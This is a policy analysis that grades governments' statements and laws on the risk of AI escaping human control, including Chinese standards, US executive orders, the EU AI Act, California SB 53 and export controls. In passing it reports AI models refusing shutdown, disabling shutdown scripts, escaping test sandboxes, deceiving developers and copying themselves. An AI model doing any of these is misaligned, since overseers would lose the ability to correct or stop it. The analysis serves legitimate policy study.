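The table ranks the statements by the authority of whoever made them. Scholars are left out because they don't speak for the government.

| Who, from most to least authority | Closest words or content | Loss of control in the strict sense? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, July 2026 | "forestall loss of control" | Possibly | 2 at most |
| Foreign Ministry, September 15, 2026 | "getting out of control" | Possibly | 2 at most |
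| Foreign Ministry, September 14, 2026 | "fearmongering" | No | Below 1 |
| Standards committee, version 1.0, 2024 | AI copies itself and tries to seize control | Yes | 1 |
| Standards committee, version 2.0, 2025 | Adds a leap in intelligence; proposes circuit breakers | Yes | 2 |
| Standards committee, version 3.0, 2026 | Models have refused to shut down | Yes | 2 |
| Global Times, September 13, 2026 | "risks of loss of control" | Possibly | 1 at most |

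China's statements therefore reach level 2. They don't reach level 3, because no outsider could tell whether China had broken a promise to "constantly refine measures," and because the framework is only advisory. China had already endorsed a level 2 text at Bletchley in 2023, so its grade has not risen in three years. But China now describes the danger far more precisely than the Bletchley text's "unintended issues of control," and Xi has personally endorsed at least the general concern.

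Speakers with more authority tend to use vaguer language. A leader's statement has to suit every ministry that will quote it, while a technical committee can describe details such as a disabled shutdown script. Officials who rank between them can also be fairly specific. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems, CNA reported.

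Scholars close to the drafters have offered the boldest interpretations of version 2.0. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy, including AI whose behavior evolves beyond control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the aim was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). His commentary ran on the regulator's website, which gives it more weight than an ordinary op-ed, though the regulator could easily disown it.

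### Whether Beijing means it

Officials could have said all of this without believing it. The best argument that they do believe it is that they have mostly been addressing other Chinese officials and companies. Sheehan and Singer reason that version 2.0 probably reflects what Chinese experts think if it was written mainly for a domestic audience, and should count as diplomacy if it was written mainly for foreigners. They lean toward the domestic audience because earlier guidance had led to Chinese standards and the committee released the text at a national cybersecurity event instead of at the UN a week later.

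Version 3.0 passes part of the same test. It came out in the same annual cybersecurity week as both earlier versions, so its release shortly before Xi's trip to Washington is weak evidence that it was written for the summit. Other Chinese institutions have also taken up the subject in ways few foreigners would notice. In February 2026, a think tank under the industry ministry added loss of control and deception to its safety tests for AI models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

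Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 Shanghai conference. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. The party would have reason to listen, since it too would lose control of an AI system that escaped human control. Thorbecke likewise thinks that Xi's interest in order gives him a reason to cooperate on reducing risk, though she thinks the chance for cooperation is narrowing.

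A more cynical explanation is that China talks about the danger to gain influence over global rules. There is decent evidence for that too. Every version has an official English text, and Thorbecke thinks the latest was clearly meant for Western readers. Version 3.0 recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as a platform for international work on AI safety. Guo wants the UN to play the main role, which would give China more say than a plan drawn up by three American companies.

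The drafters also count some American policy as a safety risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, points to a clause in version 3.0 about countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software. It adds that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentator concludes that Americans fear a technology that escapes humans, whereas China fears one that escapes the order of state and society. This contrast is too simple, because the drafters evidently had both fears. The export clause has been in the framework since 2024, alongside the scenario of AI seizing control.

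A government that feared losing control of superintelligence would also want a say in the rules, and would probably trust its own rules more than a rival's, so China's desire for influence isn't evidence that its concern is insincere. Chinese officials also raise the danger at home, which makes the pursuit of influence abroad a much weaker explanation for their statements.

Most of the evidence fits the view that Chinese officials take the danger seriously and think they can manage it. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the outlet that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Officials' belief that they can manage the danger would explain why the drafters still put innovation first while describing models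 that refuse to shut down, and why Guo asks for safeguards but rejects alarm.

The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, is openly confident. Li Yangchun of the academy said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that supervised trials give companies room to make and correct mistakes, while the rules keep pace with the technology by "running alongside" it. This approach is reasonable for faulty products but much worse for a system that people can't switch off, because the first serious mistake might not be correctable. In the same report, an official at the CAC's technical support center was less confident, saying that China still lacked regular professional testing of AI systems' guardrails.

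Confidence of this kind makes an ambitious agreement less likely. A government that thinks it can control its own systems has little need for a treaty, except to restrain other countries' systems. On September 13, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He cited Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model, and proposed strengthening China's own AI security in response. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer concluded that Beijing, with its framework, was leading by example but "not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement on AI."

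Chinese officials may also be confident because their companies have had fewer frightening incidents. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks," The Korea Times reported. If Chinese AI is behind, officials could become more concerned as it catches up. Chinese AI has already had one such incident, in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that Britain's AI Security Institute was using to test it.

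## What the United States and other governments have said

China's leaders have said much the same thing about AI and human control for three years, but the American position changed with the president. Joe Biden's administration treated the possibility of AI evading human control as a reason to make policy. Donald Trump has mocked people who warn of disaster.

### From Biden to Trump

In September 2023, Biden told the UN General Assembly that governments had to make sure "we govern this technology" and not "the other way around." An executive order he signed a month later singled out large AI models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, making powerful cyberattacks possible, or permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

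The third example is loss of control in the strict sense, because a system that deceives its operators defeats their attempts to correct it. It was one of the reasons companies had to tell the government about their largest models and the results of safety tests. The wording therefore reaches level 2, and the order backed it with a reporting duty. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

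Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The future of AI, he said, "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." This is a statement of priorities, though people often quote it as a denial of the danger. A government could think loss of control quite likely and still say it.

That May, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He did not call the scenario absurd. A player in an assurance game would raise the same objection, and an agreement that reliably bound China would partly answer it. But this was one interview, and Vance did not say he would favor such an agreement.

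The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, came closer to the subject than Vance had in Paris. It says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and it recommends research on "AI control systems" and on interpretability, the study of why a model does what it does. But its concern is reliability, because unpredictable systems would be hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It lists cyberattacks and weapons among the dangers of the most powerful models. The wording reaches level 1 at most, although the research could also help against a system that resists correction.

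Since September 2026, Trump has ridiculed warnings about AI while also promising to watch it. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that in his September 22 speech to the General Assembly, he criticized claims that AI could "kill us all" and that robots could attack people. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* quotes him as also saying, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice."

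The choice of the Justice Department suggests that he wants to watch mainly for deliberate misuse. The department prosecutes people and companies, so it can charge a man who uses an AI system to rob a bank, but it can't do much about a system that its own developers are unable to shut down. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the next day that the government had clarified its law enforcement tools against "harmful uses" of the technology, which also fits misuse much better than loss of control.

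In November, at the summit of Pacific Rim economies (APEC) in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements," VOA reported. "We have to watch it," he added. "We have to be careful." He had already promised in September to watch the technology, so this is less of a softening after the summer's incidents than it sounds. In the remarks that VOA quoted, he didn't say what the bad elements were. The phrase could mean something like chatbots that help swindlers, so the statement is below level 1.

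Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. The two leaders disagree about regulation, but they did not contradict each other about control. Trump was rejecting state authority over the industry, while Xi may have meant people's ability to correct an AI system. A president could consistently oppose a global regulator and insist that people be able to shut an AI system down.

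Trump explained his refusal by telling the General Assembly that whoever wins the AI race "wins," and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot." That reason has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. He may not believe the warnings, which is the natural reading of his mockery. He may also believe them a little but fear a Chinese lead more, in which case mocking them would help him resist pressure to slow down. Xi cannot tell which from Trump's public statements, so those statements do not help create common knowledge of a shared fear.

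### Who else speaks for the United States

Kratsios explains the policy abroad more often than any other official, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described an unwritten understanding with China on military AI. Neither has departed from the president's opposition to global rules, which predates the incidents of 2026. In September 2025, the US government told the UN that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as Klare reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025).

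Members of Congress speak only for themselves, but some have gone much further than any government. On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence," according to VOA. She was using "superintelligence" in its older sense, not as Trump's name for all AI. A government that said this would be at level 2, and it would reach level 3 once it committed itself to a particular ban.

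In June 2025, at a House hearing on competition with China, the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could create an AI that every country would have to contend with. That possibility is the main argument for a global agreement, because it means a rival's accident could endanger one's own country. Three months later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing before release. The bill covers "loss-of-control" scenarios, including systems that subvert attempts to shut them down. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, called for a moratorium on new AI data centers, but he emphasized jobs and the power of technology billionaires more than loss of control.

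A handful of the 535 members of Congress can't commit the country to anything, and Congress has passed neither a pause nor a ban. Its opinion still matters a great deal for more demanding agreements, because a president can set up an incident channel on his own authority but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. No treaty is likely to pass without votes from both parties, so support for testing from Hawley, a Republican, is stronger evidence than support from another Democrat would be.

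### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On September 23, 2026, the day after Trump's speech, governments discussed the danger at a UN Security Council meeting, which makes their statements unusually easy to compare. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a New York University blog post, described it as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

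Even people close to the event had different dangers in mind. An unnamed European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of "AI losing control," but then said that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could start a war, which could happen even if each one followed its operators' instructions. The Center reported that France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which is a concern about misuse.

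The heads of three AI companies also addressed the Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments for common standards on testing, misuse and potential loss of control. Because governments could respond to those warnings, a government's silence about control is a little more informative here than it would be at an ordinary debate.

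French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that he also said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He used these points to argue for international rules, which puts France at level 2. Nineteen months earlier, France had hosted the Paris summit, whose declaration had no known passage on loss of control.

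British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband endorsed the companies' warnings but did not repeat their warning about control. He told the Council that the executives were saying "it cannot just be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world," and that "they are right" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Miliband proposed rigorous testing of the most advanced models, more openness from companies, and stronger defenses. Two of these would help with a system that escapes control, but when he discussed defenses, the danger he named was misuse. His speech rates level 2 at most, because he agreed with people who had just warned about loss of control.

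Kratsios replied for the United States that it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence," according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). By "superintelligence" he meant AI in general, as Trump had the day before. Free Press Journal reported him as also saying that concerns about AI were "not a reason to pause" development, but Xinhua reported that he said this about the technology's rapid progress. He was answering the warnings if Free Press Journal is right, but may not have addressed them at all if Xinhua is. He does not deny in either version that AI could escape control.

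Kratsios also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He concluded that UN bodies should help countries share good practices instead of building a global regulator. But the same premise is a decent argument for caution, since a country that builds systems it does not understand has less reason to expect it can correct them.

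China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He was sharper in accusing unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and making other countries take sides. He does not mention loss of control in any of the accounts, though his foreign ministry had spoken of AI "getting out of control" eight days earlier. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse," while the United States warned against its use for censorship and repression.

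Russia's deputy ambassador came closer to the subject than either. He said that reducing the risks of AI means first of all ensuring human control over how it functions. He added that states should decide on those controls at the national level, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Xinhua's one-sentence summary is weak evidence, but the remark appears to concern people's power over AI systems. He did not describe how anyone might lose that power, so Russia gets level 1 at most, the same as Xi's similar sentence in Washington.

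Russia's insistence on national decisions dates back to at least December 2024, when it warned a Council meeting against imposing Western-led rules, according to the UN's summary. Its position in 2026 was close to that of the United States. Kratsios had told the other governments that Americans would regulate for Americans and "You should do the same for your people." The two governments distrust each other's motives for proposing rules, and neither wants an outside body to write them.

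### The clearest words in Europe

The most direct statement by any head of government came from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in October 2023, shortly before he hosted the Bletchley summit. He warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through the kind of AI sometimes called superintelligence, though he also told the public not to lose sleep over it. Neither Xi nor Trump has mentioned loss of control and superintelligence together.

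Sunak's warning reaches level 2 because he used it to explain why Britain was setting up an institute to test advanced models. He was a Conservative, and Miliband belongs to the Labour government that replaced his party in 2024. British governments of both parties have thus expressed concern about extreme risks from AI, although the later wording is vaguer. In the United States, that concern did not continue after a change of party.

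The EU has no seat on the Security Council, but its AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions the danger. An introductory paragraph on why the most capable general-purpose models need special rules cites "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," the exact phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, and the risk that models could copy themselves or train other models. Such paragraphs are not binding by themselves, but they state the lawmakers' reasons, which is what level 2 requires. The main text of the law and a later code of practice set out companies' duties.

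The borrowed phrase shows that vague summit language can have practical effects. Twenty-eight countries were willing to accept it in 2023, and within a year it had become a stated reason for rules across the EU. However, the lawmakers attributed the concern to "international approaches" to AI instead of asserting it on their own authority.

European leaders have occasionally been blunter. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the European Parliament a warning from AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She did not say how AI might cause extinction, so the warning fits the scale less well than the drier passage in the law does.

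### Governments with other priorities

At the 2025 Paris summit, which he co-chaired, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi noted that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but he set the worry aside, saying that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This reassurance assumes that humans will stay in control, which is what the worried people doubt. Modi put more weight on access to AI for everyone, especially in poorer countries.

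Indian officials have been more open to the idea than their prime minister. The AI governance guidelines that India published in November 2025 are at level 1, because they list loss of control as a risk, along with deepfakes, discrimination and threats to national security. The guidelines favor innovation over restraint and do not propose a new AI law.

Pakistan, which sits on the Security Council, sees war as the pressing danger. Its defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council in September 2025 that AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited." He said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another during Pakistan's four-day conflict with India that May, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. He also warned that AI shortens the time leaders have to decide and lowers the threshold for using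 force.

Pakistan was still making the argument on November 24, 2026, when Ambassador Syed Haider Shah told the Council that humans must control decisions on using nuclear weapons and that nobody should use AI to target the systems that command them, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). This is control in the military sense, and Pakistan has an obvious reason to put it first because its rival also has nuclear weapons.

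Shah also wanted human judgment and control at every stage of a technology, from design to use, and not only for weapons. But he called technology neutral and said its effects depend on the user's intentions, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. If that is true of AI, misuse is the only serious danger, because a neutral tool never acts against its user. Pakistan's statements therefore reach level 1 at most.

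Shah also said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become a way to block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure. This worry explains why many developing countries hesitate over safety rules. A treaty that limited advanced chips would block some countries' access. Governments without a leading laboratory may suspect that countries with one would use a rule against dangerous AI to preserve their lead. Chinese newspapers voiced a similar suspicion when American companies called for a slowdown.

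African governments have given similar reasons. At the Council's debate in September 2025, Somali President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud warned of "digital colonialism." WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported that Algerian Foreign Minister Ahmed Attaf said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed for AI. Governments without those regulations have good reason to worry about depending on foreign AI before they worry about AI escaping human control. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, wanted the Council to make sure that armies do not use AI without human oversight.

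A year later, in the same military context, Liberia's ambassador told the September 2026 meeting, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe." Free Press Journal reported the remark in a passage on battlefield AI, so it remains below level 1, although the wording could also apply to superintelligence.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers brought up AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The other 66, about a third, did not mention it. The figure of 128 doesn't measure how many fear losing control of AI, since the UN's own summary listed equitable access and accountability alongside control as the main themes.

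### The grades

The grades in the table are based only on statements, so a government's laws or spending may deserve a higher grade. The grades also leave out joint texts. Counting those would put India at level 2, because it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

| Government | Best statement | Date | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Biden | Executive order on models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" | October 2023 | 2 |
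| United States, Trump | AI Action Plan: research on "AI control systems," for the sake of reliability | July 2025 | 1 at most |
| UK | Sunak: "humanity could lose control of AI completely" | October 2023 | 2 |
| EU | AI Act: "unintended issues of control" and models that copy themselves | June 2024 | 2 |
| France | Barrot: AI compared to HAL 9000, as a reason for international rules | September 2026 | 2 |
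| China | Standards committee: models have refused to shut down | September 2026 | 2 |
| Russia | Deputy ambassador: reducing risk starts with human control of AI | September 2026 | 1 at most |
| India | Governance guidelines: loss of control in a list of risks | November 2025 | 1 |
| Pakistan | Shah: human control from design to use | November 2026 | 1 at most |
| Sierra Leone | Kabba: no military AI without human oversight | September 2025 | Below 1 |
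| Liberia | Ambassador: "tomorrow's catastrophe," on military AI | September 2026 | Below 1 |

### Whether acceptance follows ideology

Ideology mostly does not explain which governments accept that superintelligence could escape human control. The popular claim that acceptance crosses ideological lines is right, but indifference crosses them too. The governments at level 2 include a communist state, a British Conservative government and an American Democratic one. Those that have said less are just as varied, since the Trump, Modi and Russian governments do not share an ideology.

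Positions follow party lines more closely inside the United States, where the change from Biden to Trump was abrupt, but not completely. Hawley, a Republican, wants tests for loss of control, and Vance took Douthat's question seriously.

A better guess, though it can't be the whole explanation, is that governments accept the danger more readily when strict rules would do little harm to their own AI industry. Britain and most EU countries have few laboratories that such rules would slow down, while Trump leads the country with the leading AI industry and says openly that he wants to keep it ahead. But the United States was also ahead under Biden, and China describes the danger in more detail than almost anyone despite having a large AI industry to protect.

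Ideology may have more influence on what governments want to do about the danger. In September 2026, France and Britain asked for common rules, while the United States and Russia wanted each country to make its own. A government could move from one level of acceptance to the next without changing its position on common rules. If Trump came to believe that superintelligence might escape human control, he could still conclude that the United States should deal with it alone.

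Biden's order gave evasion of human control as a reason for policy, and his successor cancelled it by signing another order. A government negotiating with the United States would have to ask whether an American promise based on fear of losing control would outlast the president who made it.

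## What governments have done about it

Political scientists typically judge whether a government means a promise by asking what it gives up to make the promise, or what it would lose by breaking it.

### Why a cost makes a statement believable

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, so they lose nothing if they keep it. They sink costs when they spend something up front that they can't get back whatever they do next, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

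Expensive actions are better evidence of what a government believes than inexpensive ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that stopping a country's largest training run would cost it $10 billion. A government that thinks the run might produce a system nobody can switch off would stop it. A government that only wants to look responsible would let the run continue, because the goodwill it would gain abroad by stopping is worth perhaps $1 billion to it. An outsider who sees the run stop therefore learns that the government believes the danger is real. Funding a $50 million research institute is much weaker evidence, because both governments would do it.

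CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI. It counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands. Licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities count as sunk costs. It also includes costs that a government pays over time, such as the cost of tracking how data centers use AI chips.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that sunk costs, such as money already spent, would be convincing, because an aggressive government would spend as much as a peaceful one. It gains even more from reassuring its rivals, since it needs them to stay calm until it is ready. Similarly, a government that wanted others to slow down while it raced in secret could fund a safety institute generously as cover. But it could not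 stop its own leading laboratory for that purpose, because it would lose the race.

A government's aims can change when its officials do, as happened in the United States when Trump succeeded Biden. A law gives some protection against this, because a president cannot revoke it alone.

### Laws that name loss of control

The European Union has the strictest rules. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. According to CSET, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must keep reducing and reassessing it until it is acceptable. The code's weak point is that companies propose their own criteria for what is acceptable.

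The code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting explain on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, and Meta declined to sign it. But companies must still meet the duties in the Act, so a company that ignores the code has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission fine such companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

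California followed in September 2025 with *California SB 53* (2025). Legislators named loss of control among their reasons for the law, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight while it is still being used only inside the company.

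California's rules on reporting incidents are weaker. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," but a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. If a system copied itself onto rented servers without hurting anyone, it could be unclear whether its developer had to report it to the state.

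The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company subject to it. A large company might well pay it to avoid an embarrassing disclosure.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the clause on evading control and the narrow definition of an incident. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Legislators first set the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the weaker version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

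China's guidelines on AI agents, which three government bodies issued on May 8, 2026, are the hardest to classify. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) lists "loss of operational control" among the risks to guard against, after data poisoning, privacy leaks and software vulnerabilities. Listed with those risks, the phrase seems to mean a malfunction. But in an interview translated by the newsletter Sinocism, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) traced "behavioral loss-of-control" to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions, which is closer to the strict sense of loss of control.

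Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. In the translation, this requirement reads more like a research program, since it calls for developing tools that could do these things. The firmest provisions cover sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can demand registration, testing and recalls. Users must also keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The chapter on security sets no fines of its own.

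| Measure | Who must comply | Main duty concerning control | Maximum penalty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Assess loss of control and reduce it to an acceptable level | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3 |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan; report some incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 3 |
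| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million | Nearly the same, with 72 hours to report | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 |
| China, guidelines on agents | Developers, platforms and regulators | Develop ways to block and recover from improper behavior | None in the security chapter | 2 |

The first three measures reach level 3 because anyone can check whether the authorities set up the reporting systems and enforce the duties they wrote into law. They don't clearly reach level 4, because the companies bear most of the cost. New York even bills the developers for the office that supervises them. Only the EU's rules come close to making a company stop work on a system it can't control.

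Two of these laws were passed by US states, California and New York, which can't sign a treaty. California's SB 53 also gives way wherever federal law conflicts with it. But most of the leading American laboratories are in California, and its legislators named the danger even though they had a large industry to lose. This counts against the suggestion that only governments without such an industry accept the danger.

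### Safety institutes

Several governments pay institutes to test advanced models, which is the most direct public spending on the problem. Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The following year Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up an American counterpart, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own. These sums cover different periods, so they don't show who spends the most per year.

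The two leading AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names suggest more interest in misuse and competition, though the British institute still tests whether models can get around their controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

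The institutes can require very little of companies. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with them, and CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, expects such agreements to be insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness. Britain cannot recover the money it has spent on its institute, and Sunak cited loss of control when he announced it. On a generous reading, the spending therefore reaches level 4, though a government that feared only hackers and terrorists would want much the same institute.

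### Conduct that points the other way

The same governments have put far more effort into speeding up AI. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and on the day he released it he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. Six months after its AI Act entered into force, the EU announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. California's SB 53 itself includes a plan for a public computing cluster to help researchers develop AI.

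China's guidelines on AI agents are part of "AI plus," a national campaign to spread AI through the economy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The government wants smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). A government that expected agents to resist correction would probably not set such a target unless it was confident it could stop them. Many Chinese experts are confident that agents can be stopped, according to Geopolitechs. They think the frightening scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions, and they expect limits on computing power, credit and access to hold.

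In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, more than twice the annual budget that the Institute for Progress proposed for CAISI. The Defense Department later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the main questions in the dispute, which include whether language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons and what a contract for "any lawful use" permits. These questions concern who may use a system and for what, so the dispute is poor evidence of what the department thinks about systems that resist their users. It does show that a company's limits on the use of its own models can lead to conflict with the government.

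On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to press reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In Fearon's terms, a public pledge ties the hands of whoever makes it only if some audience will punish them for breaking it. This accord mostly commits the companies, so if one of them dismissed its auditor, the government would not have broken any promise of its own.

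### The chip rule of November 16

The US government's most expensive restrictions have been on AI computing power abroad. American rules already barred sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals.

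The United States now requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows a data center anywhere will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data center later starts serving such customers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exception for some American companies.

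A government worried about loss of control could want this rule because fewer laboratories would be able to train the most powerful systems, and those in the lead would have more time to make theirs safe. The rule would also appeal to a government that only wanted to beat its competitors, because it slows them down.

How the United States uses its lead would be better evidence of whether it cares mainly about safety. If it does, it could use some of the time it gained to test its own models for longer or to hold one back. The chip rule doesn't require any American laboratory to do either. The government also still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license. That fits a policy of staying ahead better than it fits a fear that any large training run might go wrong.

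Officials have given reasons of both kinds. When the Biden administration announced an earlier chip rule in January 2025, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo cited both "the national security risks associated with AI" and the need to keep the technology from adversaries, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in the new one. Four days after the new rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was a safety argument, but it concerned misuse rather than loss of human control.

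Domestic politics may explain the timing better than either motive. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting chips to China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show" that it was cracking down.

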